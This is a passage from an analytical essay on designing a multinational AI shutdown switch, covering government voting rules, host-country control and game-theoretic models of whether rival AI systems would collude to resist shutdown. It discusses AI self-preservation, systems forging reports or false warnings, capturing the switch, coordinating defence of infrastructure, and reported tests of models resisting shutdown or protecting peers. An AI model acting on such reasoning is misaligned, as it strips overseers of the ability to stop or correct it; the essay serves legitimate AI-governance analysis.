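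The best rule depends on how bad a missed emergency is compared with a needless shutdown. Suppose one suspected emergency in 100 is real, and a needless shutdown counts as a loss of 1. If missing a real emergency counts as a loss of 10, requiring three governments to agree gives the lowest expected loss. If it counts as 100, requiring two is best, and if it counts as 1,000, any one government should be able to order a shutdown. Countries that disagree about how dangerous AI is will therefore disagree about the rule, even if they accept every number in the table.

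At the same error rates, a two-member council that needs consensus, like the one in MIRI's draft, would order a false shutdown in 0.25 per cent of scares but fail to order a shutdown in 51 per cent of emergencies. That may be why the draft also lets countries act alone. MAIM corresponds to the top row of the table, except that each false alarm means an attack on another country. MSADS requires 30 per cent of members to agree, which rounds up to two out of five. With ten members, three would have to agree, and the rates would be 1.2 per cent for a false shutdown and 0.16 per cent for failure, both lower than for two out of five. Adding members helps because each one's errors matter less, provided the errors are independent.

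### When governments make the same mistake

If five allied governments shared control of a shutdown, their judgments about whether to use it probably wouldn't be independent. Allies share intelligence, and all five might rely on the same satellite company or the same report from an AI developer. If that report is wrong, they may all make the same mistake. An AI system that could forge the report could mislead all five governments through a single source.

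Suppose half of each government's errors have a cause that all five share. A faulty report convinces everyone in 2.5 per cent of false scares, and a threat or a deception stops everyone from acting in 15 per cent of real emergencies. The remaining errors are independent, and each government's overall error rate is still 5 per cent in false scares and 30 per cent in real emergencies. If any one government can trigger a shutdown, the chance of failing to act in a real emergency rises from 0.24 per cent with fully independent errors to 15 per cent. If three must agree, the chance of a false shutdown rises from 0.12 to 2.5 per cent. Requiring unanimity still fails in 68 per cent of emergencies, down from 83 per cent, because governments that share their errors agree more often.

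Political pressure has a similar effect. If one powerful country can make two allies vote with it, that country controls the decision under a rule that requires three votes out of five. The group's error rates are then its own, 5 and 30 per cent.

The number of independent sources of information therefore matters more than the number of votes. MIRI's draft partly preserves this independence by having the United States and China gather their own intelligence. But its technical body also passes everything it learns to both countries, so a mistake by that body could mislead both. Governments could reduce this risk by recording their own assessments before seeing anyone else's, though this takes time, and some countries cannot make an assessment without help.

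### The country that has the machines

After governments vote for a shutdown, somebody in the host country still has to turn off the data centre, or at least let others do it. If three of the five governments must agree, the vote succeeds in 84 per cent of emergencies. If the machines are in two countries and each country has a 90 per cent chance of carrying out the decision, the chance that everything stops is 0.84 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 68 per cent. The true chance could be lower, because a host that voted against a shutdown is the most likely to ignore the result.

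If one country hosts Alder's main data centres, its government can also close them at any time without anyone's permission, whatever the treaty says about voting. The treaty can make that unlawful or expensive, but the country still controls the buildings, the police and the power lines. Each host can therefore stop the machines on its own territory, but not those elsewhere. It can also use this power to threaten others, since customers abroad may depend on those machines.

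Taiwan has a slower, partial off-switch because its factories make most advanced AI chips. Including Taiwan in a treaty is hard because many governments don't recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues cite nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

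Governments could weaken the host's advantage by building the voting rule into the machines. Scher and colleagues mention several ways to do this as possible additions to their draft treaty, mainly to deter countries from leaving. The United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters, so that either could permanently disable the other's chips. New chips could also require licences signed by several countries. If a chip needs signatures from s of n countries, it stops when n − s + 1 of them refuse. For example, if four of five countries must sign, any two can stop the chips by refusing. But neither method prevents the host from switching off the chips by itself.

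Another option is to move important data centres to a third country that could seize or destroy them if a member withdrew. Most of the problem would remain, because the third country would become the host. It might be more neutral, but Alder's owner and customers would then depend on its government.

### Why governments might not keep their word

Once the machines are off, each government will worry that another will restart first. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. If the United States and China both paused, without enforcement elsewhere, they might have a couple of years before someone else caught up.

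Two governments may both prefer that neither restarts its AI systems, yet each may restart because it suspects that the other is about to. Suppose each government values both sides staying off at 3, restarting at 2 whatever its rival does, and staying off alone at 0. If it thinks its rival will stay off with probability q, staying off has an expected value of 3q, so it should stay off only if q is above two-thirds.

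Inspections could raise that confidence. A shutdown is fairly easy to verify because a data centre that is off uses little electricity and gives off little heat, and inspectors or satellites could watch for a change in either. Checking what a running chip is computing is harder. But neither inspectors nor satellites can monitor chips in unknown locations, and nobody knows exactly how many chips have been smuggled into China. That doubt could keep q below two-thirds even if the Chinese government had hidden nothing.

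Destroying the chips would ease the fear of a sudden restart. Scher and colleagues say that a country without chips or chip factories might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. But an irreversible shutdown would do far more harm if the alarm was false. Their draft instead keeps existing chips under inspection, and they accept that this leaves less warning if a country breaks the agreement.

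Governments will also want to exempt their armed forces. If Birch plans a navy's supply routes as well as trading commodities, exempting military computers leaves part of Birch running. An exemption also gives governments a reason to relabel civilian sites as military. The US Department of Defense has already called one of SpaceXAI's data centres critical to national security. MIRI's draft requires each country to declare all its large clusters, but neither power seems likely to show foreign inspectors the computers used to plan its defence. It might be more realistic for each country's officers to shut down their own military systems at an agreed time while the other country checks the power use from outside. Neither country would like being without those systems during a crisis, and each would suspect the other of keeping some running.

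Finally, someone could capture the body that controls the switch. An AI system might do this by hacking or deception, and a government by placing its own people in charge. Captors might trigger a shutdown to hurt rivals, or declare a dangerous system safe. If k of n governments must agree to a shutdown, a captor must control k of them to cause one and n − k + 1 to prevent one. With five governments and a threshold of two, a captor needs two to cause a shutdown and four to prevent one. With a threshold of three, a captor needs three for either. The separate switches in MSADS are a sensible protection against capture of the central body. But each switch could be stolen, and a thief with enough of them could stop most of the world's leading AI systems.

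### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

No agreement of this kind was close in late 2026, but the United States and China had begun to talk. On 20 September, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The proposal left out export controls on chips, the chokepoint that the United States already uses against China.

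Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi called for safeguards while Trump resisted restrictions. On 26 September, both governments said they had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

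The channel is the firmest of these commitments because both governments announced it, but the leaders' talks ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). In mid-November, the public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

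Other reported agreements rest on what American officials have said. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). By 28 November neither side had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

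None of these announcements includes a shared power to stop AI systems, or a promise by either country to stop its own. If Birch escaped in the United States, American officials could use the channel to warn Chinese officials, and each government would then decide separately what to shut down. The warning might save hours, but it could also be false, so Chinese officials would need some way to check it themselves before shutting anything down.

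## Whether rival AI systems would unite to protect what they share

Suppose both governments agree to close every data centre that runs Alder, Birch or Cedar. The argument's seventh premise is that the three systems do not jointly prevent this. When people shut down Alder alone, Birch and Cedar lose nothing and may pick up its customers. A collective off-switch threatens all three, which gives them a reason to work together that they would otherwise lack.

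### Why most goals favour staying on

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) describes a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play while it is off, so it will try to stop anyone from turning it off, even if it doesn't fear death or value its own survival. Omohundro later restated the argument in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016).

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* examines a version of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's more general argument, which holds that self-preservation raises the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so agents with very different goals are likely to pursue it. Alder's software business, Birch's trading and Cedar's drug design all stop when the power does. If each system pursues self-preservation and all of them run on the same data centres and grids, each has a reason to keep that infrastructure working.

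Whether rival systems would unite against a shutdown depends on their goals. A system that cares only about finishing today's task has little reason to resist a shutdown planned for next week. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* adds that an AI system may have several goals, including respect for what people want. Staying on might serve one goal and damage another, so we can't conclude that a system would resist without specifying its goals and how much weight each has. The most important case here is also the hardest to establish, because the systems would have to resist even when their own actions were leading to a catastrophe. A catastrophe would badly set back many goals, including Birch's if it destroyed the markets Birch trades in, and Cedar's if it left no patients for Cedar's new drugs.

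Each system also has to realise that a shutdown is likely, that it would be among those stopped, and that it could do something about it. Finally, the systems have to trust each other enough to act together, although they are rivals and any of them might gain by betraying the rest.

### A shared threat

States with opposed aims sometimes unite against a shared threat. Walt (1988), in *Testing theories of alliance formation*, argues that states ally against whichever state threatens them most, which need not be the most powerful. The threat depends on how powerful and how near a state is, how able it is to attack and how aggressive its intentions seem. Although the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union together spent roughly 4.5 times as much on defence as Germany did in the Second World War, they allied against it because its conduct made it seem more dangerous to each of them than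 the other two did.

By the same reasoning, Alder, Birch and Cedar might unite against much weaker people if those people controlled the breakers and seemed ready to use them. But the theory can also predict that one of the systems would side with people against another. If Alder is about to take over Birch's servers, Alder is the greater threat to Birch, and Birch's natural allies are the people who can shut Alder down.

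Whether rival AI systems would unite depends heavily on what they believe about people's intentions. Critics of Walt's theory pointed out that the democracies were slow to unite against Hitler in the 1930s. *Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller, 1994) reports Walt's reply that Hitler's aims were ambiguous until the Munich agreement of 1938, and that the democracies responded vigorously once those aims were clear. An off-switch that people keep for emergencies is a more ambiguous threat than an order to shut everything down on a set date. All of this evidence comes from states, which have armies, territory and long histories with each other, so it shows only that rivals can unite.

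### Who would pay for the defence

A group with a common interest may still fail to act on it. If Alder successfully defends the power supply, Birch and Cedar stay on too, whether or not they helped. Economists call such a benefit a public good. Olson (2008), in *collective action*, explains that each member of a group would rather leave the effort to the others, so groups often fail to act in their common interest. Consumers and taxpayers, for example, mostly don't organise to pursue the interests they share.

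Olson allows two exceptions to free-riding, and both make the off-switch less reliable. One is small groups, where each member gets more of the benefit of its own effort. In a group of five, each gets a fifth, compared with a millionth in a group of a million. Members of a small group can also see what the others are doing and bargain with them. Three or five leading AI systems would be the kind of group that Olson expects to cooperate, given time. Free-riding would protect the off-switch better if the relevant actors were millions of separate copies following different instructions.

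The other exception is a group that can reward members who contribute or punish those who don't. Trade unions do this when they make membership a condition of employment. AI systems might do it by refusing to trade with a system that hadn't contributed. They couldn't do it by withdrawing the defence, because they would lose their own power too. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes this point about any subgroup that would gain by acting alone.

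Unequal benefits make action more likely. Suppose a defence takes 12 units of resources and is worth 50 units in total to five systems. If each gains 10, none will build it alone. If Alder gains 30 and the others gain 5 each, Alder will build it even if the others contribute nothing. Olson calls this the exploitation of the great by the small, and finds it in military alliances. The largest system might therefore defend everyone's infrastructure without any agreement.

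The companies that own the AI systems must also choose whether to unite, and they can do so much sooner than the systems can. A few large owners could organise against a shutdown law, as other concentrated industries do against laws they dislike.

### A game with five systems

How many systems have to contribute also matters. In *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, Palfrey and Rosenthal analysed games in which a group gets a benefit only if enough of its members make a fixed contribution. Suppose there are five AI systems, and each gains b if the infrastructure stays on. Each system that contributes to its defence permanently gives up c, and the defence succeeds if at least k systems contribute.

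One system's contribution changes the result only if exactly k − 1 of the other four contribute. With fewer, the defence fails anyway, and with more, it succeeds anyway. Contributing is therefore rational when

b × P(exactly k − 1 of the other four contribute) > c

If each of the others contributes with probability q, independently, the formula for the governments' votes gives that chance as

C(4, k−1) × q^(k−1) × (1 − q)^(5−k)

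The table gives the results when the benefit is ten times the cost. The last column gives the largest cost, as a share of b, that could be worth bearing, whatever q is.

| Contributors needed | Contribute if q is | Largest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 43.8% | 100% of b |
| 2 | Between 2.7% and 66.5% | 42% |
| 3 | Between 15.2% and 84.8% | 37.5% |
| 4 | Between 33.5% and 97.3% | 42% |
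| 5 | Above 56.2% | 100% |

When one contributor is enough, a system should contribute only if it doubts that anyone else will. If all five reason this way and choose at random, each contributes with probability 43.8 per cent, and 5.6 per cent of the time nobody does. This kind of defence becomes less reliable as the number of systems grows, because each relies more on the others. It would fail only 1 per cent of the time with two systems, but almost 10 per cent of the time with a very large number.

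When all five systems must contribute, none can free-ride, but one refusal wastes the others' effort. So each should contribute only if it trusts the others to do so too.

These results assume the systems can't talk to each other. If they can, they may agree on which k of them will contribute. Such an agreement holds without enforcement as long as b is greater than c, because each of the k knows the defence fails without its contribution. Palfrey and Rosenthal likewise found that it is an equilibrium for exactly the required number of players to contribute, meaning no player gains by changing its choice alone. But if two or more contributors are needed, it is also an equilibrium for nobody to contribute. The systems could remain in that equilibrium even though all of them would prefer the one in which k contribute.

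### One defender or every link

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compares ordinary public goods, where everyone's contributions add up, with two other cases, which correspond to the top and bottom rows of the table. In a best-shot case, only the largest contribution counts, and groups fall further short of what would be best for them than with ordinary public goods. In a weakest-link case, such as a chain or a sea wall, only the smallest contribution counts, and groups fall short by much less. Hirshleifer thought this explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when the community's survival may depend on each person doing their part.

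Resistance to a shutdown could involve both best-shot and weakest-link problems. A lawsuit that overturned the shutdown law would be a best-shot defence, since one owner could bring it and the rest would benefit. Secrecy is a weakest-link problem, because any one member could expose a joint plan by reporting it.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the same cases to computer security. In a weakest-link system, the member with the least to gain relative to its costs determines the system's reliability. If members' costs differ, adding members makes the system less reliable, because a new member may have higher costs than any existing one. A secret shared by five AI systems could therefore be harder to keep than one shared by two.

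Varian also considers an opponent who tries to make the defence fail. If the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts, the side that finds effort less burdensome relative to its stake has the advantage. A defender with the advantage does just enough to make the attacker give up. Otherwise, it has to try as hard as it can while the attacker keeps up the pressure. People who thought their survival was at stake would be hard to discourage, but an official carrying out a shutdown that seemed unnecessary might give up quickly.

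In experiments with people, Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the least free-riding in weakest-link games and the most in best-shot games, as the theory predicts. However, Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran (2010), in *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods*, found that people playing a single round often failed to coordinate when the group had to reach a minimum total. Imposing that minimum did not help and often made things worse.

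*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had seven language-model agents play a similar game for 15 rounds. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool, which grew by 60 per cent and was then split equally. With all seven in one pool, an agent got back only about 0.23 tokens for each one it put in. Agents could choose to play in a group whose members could spend extra tokens to reward or punish each other. Each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if all contributed fully, and 40 if none did.

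Agents running Llama 3.3 contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about the same as people in an earlier experiment. Agents running o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, contributed 5.4 and free-rode 69 per cent of the time. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to cooperation. Their results are mixed, though, because another reasoning model, o3-mini, contributed more on average when set to reason harder (12.6 tokens, against 9.3 at the lowest setting).

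These models were much weaker than those of late 2026, and they had only tokens to lose. They couldn't talk to each other, and their identities changed every round, so they couldn't make an agreement or track who had broken one. The experiment is some evidence that AI agents free-ride under such conditions. Alder, Birch and Cedar could probably cooperate better, since they know who their rivals are and can exchange messages.

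### Sparing the systems that cooperate

People can make it harder for the systems to unite by promising not to shut down any system that stays out of the resistance or reports it. People can keep that promise only if they can shut down some systems and leave others running.

Suppose Birch values continuing to run at 10. A plan to resist has a 50 per cent chance of working, and joining it carries a penalty of 1, so joining is worth 5 − 1 = 4. If people can shut systems down selectively, and Birch thinks there is an 80 per cent chance they will keep their promise to leave it running, reporting the plan is worth 8. Birch should report the plan at any probability above 40 per cent. If people can only cut power to the whole data centre, Birch will be shut down along with Alder even if it reports the plan. Reporting is then worth nothing, so Birch should join.

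An indiscriminate shutdown gives rival AI systems a reason to unite, because it would stop loyal and hostile systems alike. If the shutdown is selective, a system benefits from breaking with the others.

With a collective switch, officials could make a weaker offer: to restart cooperative systems first, since a power cut leaves their files intact. If Birch thought it had a 50 per cent chance of restarting soon, reporting would be worth about 5, slightly more than resisting. But that promise is harder to believe, because after a crisis bad enough to justify a blackout, officials might not restart any of the three systems for years, and they would first have to be convinced that Birch's help was sincere.

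A collective switch can even give the systems a reason to report each other if its use depends on what they do. Suppose officials announce that they will shut everything down if they lose control of any one system, and Birch estimates that Cedar's behaviour makes this 30 per cent likely. Birch's expected loss from Cedar's behaviour is then 0.3 × 10 = 3. If Birch loses only 1 by reporting Cedar, and can do so early enough for people to stop Cedar alone, it does better by reporting. This incentive disappears once Birch is sure that the power will go off anyway.

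People are therefore in the best position if they have both kinds of shutdown, use the selective kind first, and have a record of sparing systems that cooperated. If officials once broke a promise to spare such systems, probably no system would believe the next one.

### A system that gains from a blackout

Some systems would be less exposed to a shutdown than others, although the calculations so far give them all the same benefit from keeping the infrastructure running. If Cedar has a site with its own power station and a large stock of chips, it might keep working through a shutdown that stopped Alder and Birch, and then take over their customers.

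Suppose Cedar's position is worth 10 if every system keeps running, 14 if only its rivals are shut down, and 0 if it is shut down too. With an 80 per cent chance of surviving the shutdown, it expects 0.8 × 14 = 11.2, which is more than 10, so it prefers the shutdown. The break-even chance is 10/14, or about 71 per cent. Above that, Cedar has no reason to help with the defence and some reason to sabotage it.

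Schweller made a similar criticism of Walt's theory of alliances. He argued that states unite against a threat to keep what they have, but usually join the stronger side for gain, and may do so when they are not under threat. Cedar might likewise side with the officials for gain, without sharing any of their aims.

A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* discusses, gives the same two-sided result for a single agent. If an agent's preferences meet six conditions, it will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button when it expects a better outcome without a shutdown, and will try to cause a shutdown when it expects a better outcome from one. The most disputed condition is that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it has interfered with the button. If the same reasoning holds for a switch that stops several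 systems, the ones that survive a shutdown best would be the most eager to trigger it, perhaps by giving officials a false warning.

Cedar's advantage might not last, because it would be the only large system still running. People could give it their full attention, and it would still need them to make new chips. If Cedar expects to be the next target, surviving the first shutdown is worth less than 14 to it.

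Differences like these make joint resistance less likely, but they don't make the switch more useful, because the system with the least reason to defend the shared infrastructure is also the one a shutdown is least likely to stop.

### Could the systems collude?

K. Eric Drexler, who studies advanced technologies, thinks people can prevent AI systems from colluding, even systems far more capable than humans. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes an arrangement in which several systems propose answers to people's questions, and others with different training and opposed objectives look for faults. Any one of these critics might expose a deception. The systems can exchange information only through a few channels, and they don't remember earlier rounds. Drexler doesn't assume that any of them is trustworthy.

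*AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, an adaptation of that section, lists conditions that help or hinder collusion. The last column of the table applies them to rival systems that share infrastructure.

| Condition | Helps collusion | Hinders collusion | Alder, Birch and Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Small | Large | Small, unless copies act separately |
| Defectors | Part of the group is enough | Everyone has to take part | Secrecy needs all three, a defence may need one |
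| Similarity | Shared histories and aims | Different histories, opposed aims | Opposed aims, but perhaps similar training |
| Communication | Free | Limited | Free while they are online |
| Decisions | Repeated and visible | Made once and hard to observe | Repeated and partly visible |
| Knowledge of the situation | Shared by all | Not shared | A shutdown law would be public |

Most of these conditions favour collusion. Drexler's argument is about systems that one designer sets up so that they can't easily cooperate, but nobody controls how competing companies' systems interact on the Internet. People could still change some of these conditions, for example by restricting how the systems communicate or by using many different AI systems to monitor them.

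Drexler's critics doubt that such arrangements would hold up against much smarter systems. If 20 of these systems would all do better by cooperating than by betraying each other, the critics expect them to find a way to cooperate, possibly one that no person had thought of. Very capable systems might predict each other's decisions well enough to cooperate only with those that would cooperate in return. People couldn't predict the systems this well, so they would be left out of the deal. Omohundro mentioned in a 2008 talk that a system could also make a commitment believable by changing its own goals so that it valued retaliation for its own sake, then showing the change to others.

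Drexler replies that the critics should state their assumptions. He argues that giving up a promising approach to safety would require something close to a proof, and that appealing to how clever the systems will be does not provide one. Some people who accept Drexler's case for large, carefully designed groups still think two unrestricted systems would almost certainly collude once they were capable enough.

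Another reply to the critics is that AI systems with different goals would compete for the same resources, so each has as much reason to side with people as with its rival. That would be right if one system's loss were always another's gain, but in a collective shutdown both lose. If Alder and Birch each expect an even chance of beating the other, they both prefer that contest to being switched off together. They could cooperate until the danger had passed and then turn on each other. This gives them a reason to want a deal, but each still has to believe that the other won't strike first.

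In tests in 2025 and 2026, including those in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, some leading models sometimes resisted shutdown or protected another model without being told to. The tests don't establish why they did so or whether they would do it in a real crisis. Researchers quoted by Fortune (2026) suggest that models may be imitating how people protect each other, or may be generally averse to harming other agents. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* points out that the most comprehensive test of shutdown resistance involved no serious harm, and that in later tests three leading models stopped resisting when the instructions were clearer.

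Protecting one other model in a test is also very different from several rivals each contributing to the defense of a power grid. The motive matters because the five-system game assumes that each system weighs what it would gain and lose. A model that protected others out of habit might contribute even when it gained nothing, and a promise to spare Birch might not persuade it to report Alder.
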